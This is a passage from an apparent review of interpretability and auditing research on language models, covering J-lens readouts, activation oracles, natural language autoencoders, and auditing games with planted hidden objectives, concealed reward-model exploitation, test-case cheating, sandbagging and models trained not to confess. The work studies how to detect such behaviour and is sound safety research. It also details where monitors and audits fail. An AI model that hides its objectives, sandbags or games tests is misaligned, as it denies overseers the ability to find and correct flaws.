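They also removed the ten most active J-lens directions at every position, across a band of layers, but kept the directions for tokens the model was about to output. With the widest band, accuracy on two-step questions fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. The removal barely affected multiple-choice knowledge questions, sentiment classification or finding answers in a passage. On translation, summaries, analogies and sonnets, Sonnet 4.5 scored well below the smaller, unmodified Haiku 4.5. Performance on maths problems fell much less when the model could write out its working, presumably because the intermediate results were then in the text.

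A concept can be in the J-space without the model using it for the task at hand. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet a Spanish passage and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, Sonnet changed its answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but when asked to continue the text, it still wrote fluent Spanish. "Spanish" had appeared in the readout for both tasks. When a word appears in the readout, researchers therefore still need an intervention to test whether the model is using it.

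### Limits and criticisms of the J-lens

The lens can only output single tokens. "Prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in text a model reads, appears as two separate words, and a reader has to notice that they belong together. Many concepts have no token, so what the lens can find depends partly on the vocabulary. Chinese tokens often hold more meaning than English ones. In Qwen 3.6 27B, the reviewer's team found tokens meaning "what does it mean" on ambiguous text, such as a line that might be poetry. Subtracting the directions for these tokens made the model worse at working out the context, although the result is preliminary. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) extends the approach to longer phrases.

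A list of words also leaves out how they relate. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" could come from a model that represents it as true that spiders have eight legs or from one that is about to deny it. The readouts are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers, and nobody knows whether the lens fails there or those layers contain nothing to read out.

The most basic criticism is that the central result follows from how models are trained. Models are trained to predict tokens, so directions linked to tokens should be useful to them. The J-lens also selects directions by their effect on output, so those directions would almost certainly affect what the model reports. Gurnee and colleagues accept the second point and suggest something like the first, since a format close to the vocabulary is convenient for a system that can only produce words. The outside review proposes a mechanism in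 which many parts of a network have to use the same direction for each concept, and if training slightly favours the direction that leads to outputting the word, that preference accumulates over many prompts.

This account explains why the lens works, but the intermediate steps are no less real for it. Simply promoting the word "ant" would not have made the model say "6", as the ant swap did. The criticism is stronger against the paper's comparison with the "global workspace", a neuroscience theory that information becomes conscious when many specialised parts of the brain can use it. The Intrinsic Perspective's *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall* calls the averaged readout "smeared reportability" and points out that language models lack the modules and feedback loops of earlier workspace theories. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge those differences and take no position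 on whether models have experiences.

*Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes the lens more modestly, as an estimate of what the model may output later. In the paper's analysis, the lens mostly reflects a few concepts over a short horizon. If so, the lens could miss a plan that the model never comes close to putting into words.

### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. It is usually a lightly fine-tuned copy of the model under study. The investigator inserts recorded activations into the oracle's prompt in place of some tokens and adds a question in ordinary English, such as "Is this text positive?"

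Anthropic's *Activation Oracles* (December 2025) describes three kinds of training question. In the first, the oracle has to predict how a model will behave after receiving an instruction, such as to act like a pirate. The second kind consists of yes-or-no questions from seven existing classification datasets. In the third, the oracle has to reproduce the text just before or after the activation. This requires no human labels, so the supply of examples is almost unlimited.

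Oracles trained this way worked on material very different from their training data. According to the summary in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), they could even recover secrets that fine-tuning had put into a model and that appeared nowhere in its conversations.

Later reports were less encouraging. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (Jakkli and colleagues, 2026) reports that the publicly released oracles for Qwen3 often gave answers too vague to be wrong, and confidently made things up when asked for detail. In one example, a model was solving a problem about arranging plates in a circle. The oracle mentioned arrangements of letters, which was close, but then discussed the letters in "BANANA", which had nothing to do with the problem.

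Correct answers can also mislead. In about 600,000 of the training examples, the task is to produce nearby words, so an oracle becomes good at recovering the text around an activation. Suppose a model is about to abandon a line of reasoning, and the oracle answers "the model is uncertain about modular arithmetic". If the preceding sentence mentioned modular arithmetic, the oracle may have recovered those words and guessed the rest. Jakkli and colleagues call this text inversion. An investigator would then learn as much by reading the transcript.

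An oracle's answer also comes with no indication of how reliable it is. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, compared five ways of estimating reliability on models with a secret word. Scoring each possible word directly was more accurate for all four oracles and separated right answers from wrong ones better than any other method. This requires the auditor to list the possible words in advance, which an auditor who doesn't know what to look for can't do.

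A confident failure also doesn't show that the information is missing. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) found that fine-tuning an oracle on a concept could leave it unable to name that concept. According to a post by the same researchers, a linear probe could still detect the concept inside the failing oracle, and disabling some of the oracle's later layers restored the right answer. The oracle had received the information but failed to turn it into the right word, usually without any sign of doubt.

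*Building Better Activation Oracles* reports that training oracles on questions they could answer from the activation, but not by copying nearby text, led to modest but significant reductions in vagueness and invention.

### Natural language autoencoders

A question can also suggest its own answer, as when a researcher asks an oracle whether a model thinks its user is Russian. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) avoids this because it receives no question. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, Anthropic, May 2026) introduced the method, and Slava Chalnev independently developed a very similar one.

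An NLA has two parts, both of which begin as copies of the model under study. The activation verbaliser (AV) reads an activation h and writes a description z of up to about 500 tokens. The activation reconstructor (AR) reads only the description and tries to recover the activation. Training reduces the average of

‖h − AR(z)‖²

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning (RL), in which it writes several descriptions of the same activation and becomes more likely to write ones like those that led to the best reconstructions. The researchers report success as the fraction of variance explained:

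FVE = 1 − (average reconstruction error ÷ average error from always guessing the mean activation)

If guessing the mean gives an error of 10 and the NLA's error is 3, the FVE is 0.7.

This objective does not require readable text, and in some early runs the descriptions became garbled while the FVE kept rising. The researchers therefore added a warm start. They gave Claude Opus 4.5 snippets of text and asked it to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one. They trained the verbaliser to produce these guesses from the matching activations, and the reconstructor to do the reverse. This gave an FVE of 0.3–0.4, and RL raised it to 0.6–0.8. A penalty for drifting too far from the starting model also helped keep the text readable.

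In one test, the researchers edited the descriptions. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The NLA's description at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit, so the model seemed to have already chosen its rhyme. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrot" to "cheese", then passed the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor. They added the difference between the two results to the model's activation as a steering vector.

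A large enough addition to the activation stopped the model from rhyming with "rabbit", but the edit succeeded only about half the time. Some of the new lines were odd, such as one that ended with "a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the activation instead of adding to it did not change the rhyme in Opus 4.6, although it did in an older model at a different layer.

Because the edited description contained the word "mouse", the vector may just have promoted that word. A second experiment avoided this problem. The user asked for an odd number, but according to the system prompt, even numbers earned a reward, and Opus usually gave an even one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description. The resulting vector increased the frequency of odd numbers more than random vectors did, although the edit had not mentioned odd numbers. However, the behaviour itself depended on small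 details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

### How often the descriptions are wrong

NLA descriptions often include false statements about the text the model has just read. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 split the Opus 4.6 NLA's descriptions into claims and check each one against the text. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that 64% of claims about themes were correct, compared with 28% of claims about named people or things and 24% of claims about finer details. For a passage about Korean historical records, for instance, the description got the subject right but named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned.

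A claim is more likely to be true if it recurs in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens. Deleting a true claim also tended to harm the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the effect was too noisy to show whether an individual claim was true. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat with longer training. The researchers advise reading the descriptions for themes and confirming anything important with another method.

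All these figures are for claims about the text, which a checker can verify. People most want an NLA to tell them what the model believes or intends, and nobody has measured how often those claims are true. They may be more accurate than claims about details, because a model's general view of a situation resembles a theme. But they may also be less accurate, because the verbaliser learned how a description of a model's thoughts should sound from Claude's guesses in the warm start.

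### Why good reconstruction does not guarantee truth

If a model only ever processed text about dogs, bread or taxes, a verbaliser could write "this is about cats" for dogs, "this is about welding" for bread and "this is about chess" for taxes. The reconstructor would learn the code and recover every activation perfectly, even though every description was false.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, make this argument in general terms. Reconstruction tests whether a description contains enough information to identify the activation, and a false description can contain enough. They compare the problem to chain of thought, where people mistake text that accompanies a process for a report of that process.

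Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, which is good evidence that the information lies in the meaning of the sentences and not in odd wording. But the cats-for-dogs code would also pass this test, because a paraphrase such as "this text concerns felines" keeps the same false meaning.

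*How robust are natural language autoencoders* tested the worry. The researchers trained NLAs on Qwen 2.5 7B and changed only the guesses that Claude supplied for the warm start. One NLA started with Claude's usual guesses, and the other with guesses Claude wrote after being told to make every statement false. They counted a claim as plausible if it was true of the text.

| | Usual guesses | Deliberately false guesses |
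|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after RL | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after RL | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The two NLAs were almost equally good at reconstruction, but one made true claims roughly ten times as often as the other. RL even made the normal NLA less truthful. The Opus 4.6 NLA had a lower FVE, 0.61, but its claims were far more accurate, so FVE is a poor guide to which NLA to believe.

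In another run, the researchers ended every warm-start description with a call for the destruction of Carthage. RL removed the sentence completely within 100 steps. The sentence was the same for every activation, so it used up space without helping the reconstructor. The false statements survived because they varied with the text. Training evidently removes uninformative statements, whether or not they are true.

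This may be partly because a few true words account for most of the reconstruction score. Even when Claude was told to lie, it usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, and an NLA trained only on the part of the description about that last token reached an FVE of 0.67. These results come from one small model and a fifth of the usual number of documents, and a larger model's NLA might be harder to mislead. But *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) audited 1,517 claims from a publicly released NLA for the same Qwen model and also found that reconstruction scores are not a reliable guide to whether individual claims are true.

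### Taking the activation away

A fluent and correct description may not be based on the activation, because the translator is a capable language model and can guess well from a few recovered words. One control is to give the translator the text without the activation.

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) ran this control on earlier methods of the same family. The verbaliser did not seem to extract anything from the activations that it could not get from the target model's input, so the tests in earlier papers could not show that it was reading the model's internal state. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that a language model with the full text would probably do well on their basic tests too. They use those tests to compare NLAs with one another and do not claim that the answers require an NLA.

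In a similar but informal check, a reader who commented on the outside review used the J-lens to detect when a model had silently followed a hint. The J-lens scored 0.746, against 0.690 for a method that only weighted the words in the transcript. The difference was smaller than the margin the reader had set in advance.

The reverse control, which keeps the text the same and changes the model, is more informative. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used twelve models, three from each of four base models, each trained to conceal the word "moon", "ship" or "snow". The researchers read each group of three with the verbaliser for their base model, which had never encountered the secrets. On identical text, the descriptions named each model's own word at 12–25% of positions. The text and verbaliser were the same for all three models, so the difference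 must have come from the activations.

*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests NLAs on vectors that no text produced. It combines the activations of three words into a vector that should represent a fourth, just as "king" minus "man" plus "woman" should give "queen". At the best positions, the NLAs often named the fourth word, and controls indicated that they were not just describing one of the three words and then moving to an associated idea. At later positions, this held only for the largest model, Llama 3.3 70B.

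NLAs can therefore recover some real information from activations. The evidence is strongest for single words and simple concepts, though, and an auditor needs to know whether to trust a sentence such as "the model suspects that the user is lying". Text-only controls also leave a confound. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* points out that a verbaliser that starts as a copy of the monitored model shares its assumptions. If the model has learned a secret, the verbaliser may describe that secret from its own knowledge rather than from the activations. To rule this out, researchers can give the verbaliser activations from a version of the model that never learned the secret, along with the same text, and check that the secret disappears from the descriptions.

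### Do models know their own internals best?

Sharing a model's knowledge could also help in explaining it. Belinda Li and colleagues (November 2025) fine-tuned language models to describe what features represent, predict the results of activation patching, and say which parts of an input influenced an answer. After training on tens of thousands of examples, the models could do this for new cases. They generally explained their own computations better than a different model could, even when the other model was more capable. But the researchers took the target answers from existing interpretability methods, so a model trained this way would also learn to repeat those methods' mistakes.

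Self-reports are less reliable when models haven't been trained to give them, as Claude 3.5 Haiku showed when it wrongly described how it adds numbers. In 2025 experiments, Jack Lindsey added the vector for a concept to Claude's activations and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. At the best layer and injection strength, Claude Opus 4.1 identified the concept about 20% of the time. The model could not have inferred the concept from the conversation, because it did not appear there.

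Gurnee and colleagues repeated the experiment with J-lens directions, and Sonnet 4.5 named the injected concept in 54% of trials. The rate fell to 9% when they disabled the 1% of attention heads that best relay J-space content between positions. Disabling the same number of random heads did not reduce it, so the reports depended specifically on the heads that relay this content.

They also ran a version in which they injected nothing and wrote the opening of the model's answer themselves, with a claim to have detected a thought. The model's most likely next word was "elephant", which had already been near the top of the J-lens readout while the model was reading the question. The report was false, because nobody had injected a thought, but the word may still have come from something in the model's activations.

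## Do auditors learn more from internals than from behaviour?

Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that auditors need more than black-box access to examine an AI system rigorously. Auditors who can only send prompts will mostly find failures that someone thought to write a prompt for. With the weights, they can also use gradients to search for inputs that make the model fail, look inside the model for signs of a flaw that no prompt has triggered, and fine-tune it to see what it can do. Researchers have since tested whether auditors who use these methods actually find more problems, by asking auditors with different tools to investigate the same models with planted behaviours.

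### The auditing game

In March 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published the best-known test of this kind, which they called an auditing game. They had trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to exploit errors in reward models, the models that score a language model's answers during training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe two stages of this training. The model first learned from a large body of text that included invented documents about a fictitious Oxford study. According to these documents, all reward models share 52 biases, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate and a dislike of advice to see a doctor. The second stage taught the model to act on 47 of the biases and to hide that it was doing so. Auditors might easily notice that the model kept adding chocolate to recipes, but to win the game they had to discover the reason.

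Four teams of researchers audited the model without knowing how it had acquired its habits. Three teams had the weights and the training data, and all three found the hidden objective, using a mixture of sparse autoencoders, behavioural tests and searches of the data. The fourth could only query the model, and failed. The result fits Casper and colleagues' argument, but because the successful teams had both the weights and the training data, we can't tell how much each one helped.

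Later experiments suggest that the training data helped a great deal. In July 2025, Trenton Bricken and colleagues had AI agents play the same game in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*. A single agent won 13% of the time, and combining the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recount that these agents could win with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, but failed with one trained on text without the invented documents. The SAE may therefore have worked mainly as a complicated way to search the training data.

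Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then trained a new SAE and an NLA on generic text only. In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), agents that could not see the model's training data won 12–15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent got the model to show one of its habits, and the NLA described the habit as an instance of known reward-model biases. The new SAE had features for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected them.

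NLAs also helped agents that could search all the training data. But when agents could search only the pretraining text, which contained the invented documents, searching worked well by itself and NLAs added nothing. The agents limited to pretraining text did better than those with all the data. Agents tended to assume the problem came from the later stages of training, and when they had data from those stages, they mostly searched there.

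The 12–15% success rate is good evidence that activations can reveal a motive that conversation does not, but at least 85% of attempts still failed. The result also depended on the choice of layer, since an NLA trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model often mentioned individual biases but not reward models. The researchers had also revised the 2025 marking scheme to give more credit for evidence from internals, which they thought the old scheme undervalued. And the NLA's verbaliser, which began as a copy of the audited model, may have drawn on what it had already learned from the invented documents. This matters less to an auditor than to a scientist, because the audited model probably learned the same information.

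### Fifty-six models and thirteen sets of tools

Learning which tools work in general requires testing them on more than one model. *AuditBench*, from February 2026, contains 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. An agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each investigation and succeeded if any was right.

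| Tools the agent had besides plain chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without scaffolding | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering (white-box) | 22.3% |

The three most successful tools need no activations. In text completion, the auditor removes the chat format and has the model continue raw text. In user sampling, the model writes the user's next message, which can reveal what kind of user appeared in its training data. In prefilling, the auditor writes the first words of the model's answer. "Scaffolded" means a second model writes many varied inputs for the tool and collects the results. These tools count as black-box, although they require more control than an ordinary chat window gives.

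White-box tools helped with some models and not others, depending on how the models had been trained. The researchers planted every behaviour in two ways, training half the models on example conversations and the other half on invented documents that described the behaviour. They then trained the models not to confess, either by having them imitate evasive answers or with a method that also penalised confessions.

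| How the model learned the behaviour | How it learned not to confess | White-box tools compared with plain chat |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Imitation | Up from 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Conversations | Imitation | Change of less than 1 point |
| Documents | Confessions penalised | 3.5 points lower |
| Conversations | Confessions penalised | 3.8 points lower |

The figures are averages over five white-box tools. Activation oracles and one kind of steering did best, while the logit lens and SAEs added little for any type of model. Even on the models in the first row, scaffolded text completion, a black-box tool, reached 86.6%. On the models in the last row, though, black-box tools hardly helped either. Nine of the 12 added tools made the agent perform worse than it did with plain chat alone, and none improved its score by more than 2.1 points.

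The benchmark may understate what white-box tools can do. The researchers refined their tools on 12 of the models, all of which had learned by imitation not to confess, so the tools may suit those models better than the rest. The SAE, logit-lens and oracle tools also read activations from 50 generic questions, and a behaviour that appears only in special circumstances may leave no trace in those activations. One group of models praised everything that Anthropic researchers did but treated other people normally, and no white-box tool helped the agent find this. With scaffolded user sampling, the models wrote user messages that claimed to come from Anthropic employees, and the agent identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another.

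### Why a good tool may not help an auditor

Some tools that gave the agent little help in *AuditBench* had done well when tested on their own. Anthropic found in December 2025 that activation oracles matched or beat the best earlier method on three of four auditing tasks. In one task, a model gave hints about a secret word that it would not say. The researchers already knew that the secret was a word, so they asked the oracle, "What is the secret word?" An agent that doesn't know what is wrong with a model has to think of the right question and then recognise the answer among many irrelevant ones.

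*AuditBench* calls the difference a tool-to-agent gap and describes three causes. First, agents often neglect a tool or use it badly. In two-thirds of the runs that offered unscaffolded text completion, the agent never tried it. When agents could prefill the audited model's response, they often supplied words the model would probably have said anyway. Scaffolding helped because it handled the tool use for the agent.

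Tools can also distract the agents that use them. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents with only plain chat, and in half of these runs they used their questions to test ideas from Petri. Honesty steering produced false admissions of misalignment, which agents wasted time investigating.

Finally, an agent may have the evidence and fail to draw the right conclusion. One model cheated on programming problems by writing code that recognised the test cases. The SAE showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked only general questions about puzzles and code, and missed the cheating. In another case, Petri's summaries described a model that grew steadily more enthusiastic, and the agent mistook this for sycophancy. Such mistakes can make both white-box and black-box tools less useful, and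 a more capable agent might make fewer of them. When the agent did follow up on what the SAE showed, the tool could help a lot. On one model that opposed AI regulation, SAEs raised the number of successful runs from 1 to 8 out of 16, though activation oracles reached 14 and two of the scaffolded tools reached 15.

Internal evidence can also make a written report worse. Yoo (2026), in *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports*, had Qwen 2.5 7B write reports on 60 passages of AI policy. For some reports, Qwen was given notes about the passage. For others, it was given SAE labels, logit-lens readings and similar output from a second model that had processed the passage. Human reviewers scored how well the reports tied their claims to the passage, from 1 to 5. The average was 4.52 with the notes and 3.25 with the internal evidence.

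Yoo then gave the auditor internal evidence from the wrong passage. The auditor cited 9.65 pieces of evidence per report, almost as many as the 10.13 it had cited when the evidence was relevant. In 39 of the 60 cases, the report was largely correct about the policy but badly misused the irrelevant evidence, and only three of those 39 reports warned that the evidence was weak. The auditor was a small model, and the passage contained everything it needed to know, so internals could add little on this task. But a reader of such a report could easily mistake the technical citations for support.

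### When a model's explanation is missing or false

An auditor can sometimes learn how a model makes its decisions by asking it. In those cases, a white-box tool that gets the same answer adds nothing, and a study that never tried asking would give the tool too much credit. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark designed around this problem.

They fine-tuned 720 copies of Gemma 2 2B to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from a list of ten facts. Each copy followed its own decision tree, which used one to four of the facts. A third of the models learned to give the true reason for each decision, a third learned to give a false reason based on facts the tree ignored, and the rest learned no explanations. An agent saw ten of a model's decisions, usually with some extra information about them, then predicted what the model would decide in new cases.

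| Extra information | Accuracy, no explanations | Accuracy, true explanations | Accuracy, false explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Plain gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| SAE features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

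Relevance patching is a refined gradient method for estimating how much each part of the input affected the decision. With either gradient method, the agent scored about 3 to 6 points higher in all three groups than it did with no extra information. But when a model explained itself truthfully, the agent did better by reading the explanation than by using gradients. Gradients added useful information beyond a conversation with the model only when its explanations were absent or false. The other white-box tools gave no reliable benefit in any group.

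Zhong and colleagues also proved a limit on how much any white-box tool can help:

gain in accuracy ≤ √(½ I(Y; W | D, V, X))

Y is the model's decision in a new case, X is the list of facts in that case, W is the tool's output, D is the set of decisions the auditor has already seen, and V is the model's explanation. I, the conditional mutual information, measures how much the tool's output reduces uncertainty about the decision for someone who already has the facts of the case, the earlier decisions and the explanation. If the explanation already reveals the rule, no uncertainty remains, so I is zero and the gain must be zero. If I is 0.005 (in units based on natural logarithms), accuracy can rise by at most √0.0025, or 5 percentage points. This limit applies to a perfect auditor. A real auditor may gain much less by failing to use some of the information in the tool's output.

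To find out why most of the tools failed, the researchers examined the score each tool gave to each fact in the car-buying models. A useful tool should give a fact a high score when it is part of the hidden rule. With relevance patching, whether a fact was in the rule explained 56% of the variation in scores, and which fact it was explained 3%. With the logit lens, these figures were 2% and 47%, so it might rate a car's colour highly in every model, whether or not the model used colour to decide. Zhong and colleagues conclude that tools like the logit lens show how a model represents the task, while gradients show how it uses the information. Probes can also detect information that a model doesn't use.

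*Pando* and *AuditBench* also both put SAEs at a disadvantage by using ones trained on the original models, before the behaviours were planted. These SAEs may have had no features for what the models learned later.

Even the gradient results are modest. A program with no access to the models' internals, which only took a vote among decision trees consistent with the ten examples, scored 77.1%, 76.3% and 78.5% on the three groups. For models with false explanations, its score was within a fraction of a point of relevance patching's. The program had an advantage because it was designed for rules that are decision trees, and an auditor of an ordinary model would not know what form the rule takes.

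The advantage from gradients was also largest when examples were scarce. With three examples instead of ten, the agent with relevance patching beat the agent with no extra information by about 10 points when explanations were absent or false. The agents could not choose their examples. An auditor who could might learn much of what the gradients revealed by changing one fact at a time and checking whether the decision changed. Zhong and colleagues also had an AI research agent try to improve the method, and it gained 1 or 2 points after 78 experiments over about 25 hours.

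### Bias that ordinary tests miss

Steering has produced some of the best evidence for white-box audits. Auditors usually test for gender bias by changing "male" to "female" in a prompt and comparing the answers. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, point out that a model may also respond to subtler signs of gender, which nobody can list in full. They found a direction for gender in the model's activations, removed each prompt's existing component along it, and then added different amounts of the direction, from strongly masculine to strongly feminine. They measured how steeply the model's answer changed as the amount varied.

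In one test, models judged whether 1,000 loan applicants were bad credit risks. Negative scores in the table mean the model rated men as worse risks than women.

| Model | Stated gender changed | Gender direction steered | Strongly gendered first name added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.69 | −5.11 | −4.26 |
| Ministral 8B | −1.16 | −2.36 | −2.94 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −1.30 | −1.17 | −0.91 |
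| Fin-Llama3 8B | 1.10 | −3.66 | −1.84 |

The ordinary test found almost no bias in Llama, while steering found a good deal. The steering result alone would not have shown that the bias was real, because a steering vector can change an answer through a route the model never normally uses. Cyberey and colleagues therefore ran a new black-box test that replaced each applicant's stated gender with a first name used almost only by women or almost only by men. This test also found the bias in Llama's answers without steering. For Fin-Llama3, a model adapted to finance, the names test matched steering on the direction of the bias and contradicted the ordinary test.

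Steering found a problem that the usual test missed, and a better behavioural test confirmed it. An auditor who had thought of using names could have found it without access to the weights. The sizes of the scores are also hard to compare, because the steering score is a slope that depends on how the researchers scaled the vector, while the other scores are differences between two groups.

Behavioural tests gave no clear answer on a second task, in which models read something a defendant had said and decided whether to convict. For Saul-7B, a model trained on legal text, steering towards Black identity raised the conviction score by 19.66 with one vector and by only 4.62 with another made from different data. Changing the dialect of the defendant's words raised convictions by 2.91 points, but stating that the speaker was Black lowered them by 14.70. The steering results agree on the direction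 of the bias, unlike the behavioural ones, but that doesn't prove that either vector reflects how the model would treat real defendants.

### Models that hide their abilities

Inside access seems well suited to detecting sandbagging, in which a model conceals what it can do during a test, because a model that imitates a weaker one well may show no sign of it in its behaviour. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which a red team fine-tuned five models. Two of them did worse on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three performed normally but had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, which the red team had added to make them look suspicious. A blue team then had 160 person-hours to work out which models were sandbagging.

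The blue team classified only one of the five models correctly, when random guessing would have got two or three right on average. It caught one of the two sandbaggers, missed the other, and accused all three innocent models. It had relied too heavily on transcripts and prompting. Linear probes for deception had correctly pointed to one sandbagger across many tests, but they also responded to the double negatives, and the team could not tell when to trust them.

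In a second phase, the blue team could also fine-tune the models. Training a sandbagging model on a single correct answer from a test restored its full performance on that test, which exposed the model the team had missed. But some of the models that weren't sandbagging also improved, and the team ended with two of five classifications correct. Fine-tuning is therefore much better at showing what a model can do than at showing whether it was deliberately underperforming. That may be enough for an evaluator who only needs to know whether a model is dangerous, provided the test has clear right answers to train on.

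The UK AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* describes the white-box methods as significantly more promising than the black-box ones, but fragile. The game supports Casper and colleagues' claim that black-box access is not enough for this task. It also shows that auditors with white-box access can still accuse the wrong models. After the game, SAEs and other probes showed some promise, but only when the researchers already knew the answers.

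### How far planted behaviours resemble natural ones

Nearly all of this evidence comes from behaviours that researchers planted. These may be easier to find than natural ones because narrow fine-tuning can leave readable traces, as it did in the Qwen model trained on risky financial advice. *AuditBench* reports that, in the same study, an agent that compared activations before and after fine-tuning identified the subject of the training data much more accurately than agents that only used prompts. But mixing unrelated text into the training data mostly removed the traces, and an outside auditor would need the developer to supply the earlier version of the model to make the comparison.

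The invented documents in the auditing game may have helped in a similar way. They gave the model a written account of its flaw, which an NLA could recover. A flaw that developed gradually from imperfect rewards might leave the model without such an account. Anthropic calls the game a toy model of misalignment and asks readers to treat the results cautiously.

Other differences could make planted behaviours harder to find. The red team trained its sandbaggers directly to underperform, so the models never had to reason about it. A model that decided for itself when to sandbag might write its plan in its chain of thought, where a monitor could read it. Taylor and colleagues add that such a model might also resist attempts to draw out its abilities, which would make fine-tuning less effective than it was on their password-locked models.

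*AuditBench* found that the agent's success depended heavily on how the model was trained. With the same 14 behaviours, its average success across tools fell from 51.3% on the easiest type of model to 22.2% on the hardest. Nobody knows which type is most like a model that went wrong by accident, so a claim that white-box tools do or don't help auditors needs to hold across several kinds of training before it is good evidence about ordinary models.

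### Who can look inside

Most outsiders could not use these tools on the leading closed models. The AI Security Institute wrote in December 2025 that the methods that showed promise in its game, fine-tuning and probes, require more access than developers often grant to external evaluators. Regulators may have legal powers to ask for more. The European Union's AI Act, for example, lets the European Commission request access to a general-purpose model through an interface or other technical means, though this does not amount to routine inspection of activations.

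Anyone can inspect an open-weight model, which is why Llama, Qwen and Gemma appear so often in this research. Anthropic's staff ran the main experiments on Claude's internals. Outsiders who want to understand a closed model might therefore study an open one that behaves similarly and assume the same explanation applies to both.

In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption on 11 models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. They asked yes-or-no questions about short passages and recorded the log-odds of each answer, the natural logarithm of the probability of "yes" divided by that of "no". They then deleted one sentence at a time and measured how much the log-odds changed. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 80%, the log-odds are ln(0.8 ÷ 0.2), about 1.39. If deleting a sentence lowers the probability to 50%, the log-odds fall to zero,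 so the sentence contributed 1.39.

Models' answers were more alike than the influences on those answers. The median r², the share of variation in one model's results that another's could account for, was 0.718 for answers, 0.451 for the effects of deleting sentences, and 0.168 for the effects of deleting single words. Some of the similarity in answers came from both models answering correctly. But on questions that both got right, the effects of deletions were more similar across models than their confidence was.

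Similar internals were not a reliable guide either. Open models' average attention patterns were nearly alike (median r² of 0.904), but those patterns explained almost none of the variation in which sentences mattered. Deleting a sentence also changed different models' final activations by similar amounts (0.843), but how far the change pointed towards "yes" or "no" was much less similar across models (0.201).

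An open model can still be a good substitute for a closed one on some questions. Chlenski and colleagues used Qwen 2.5 14B to predict which sentence of a passage mattered most to GPT-4o. For a third of the questions, one sentence gave the strongest support for the answer. On these, Qwen picked the right sentence 82% of the time, compared with 63% for a simple method based on overlapping words and 29% for chance. On the remaining questions, Qwen was right only 47% of the time. An auditor would therefore need to check how well the two models match on the relevant kind of question before relying on the substitute.

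Even that check needs some cooperation from the developer, because it uses the probabilities behind the closed model's answers. Chlenski and colleagues had to leave out Claude and GPT-5, which do not give users those probabilities. Their tests compare which parts of the input affect each model's answers. It is harder to tell whether a circuit or steering vector found in an open model has a counterpart in a closed one, and testing this directly requires the closed model's weights.

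## Can internals show why a model misbehaved?

In the auditing experiments, researchers had planted the behaviour, so they could tell whether each auditor's answer was right. When a model misbehaves on its own, investigators have no known answer. They have to test an explanation by using it to predict, for example, what the model will do when they replay the episode with one detail changed, or what they will find in its training data.

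### Why written reasoning is not enough

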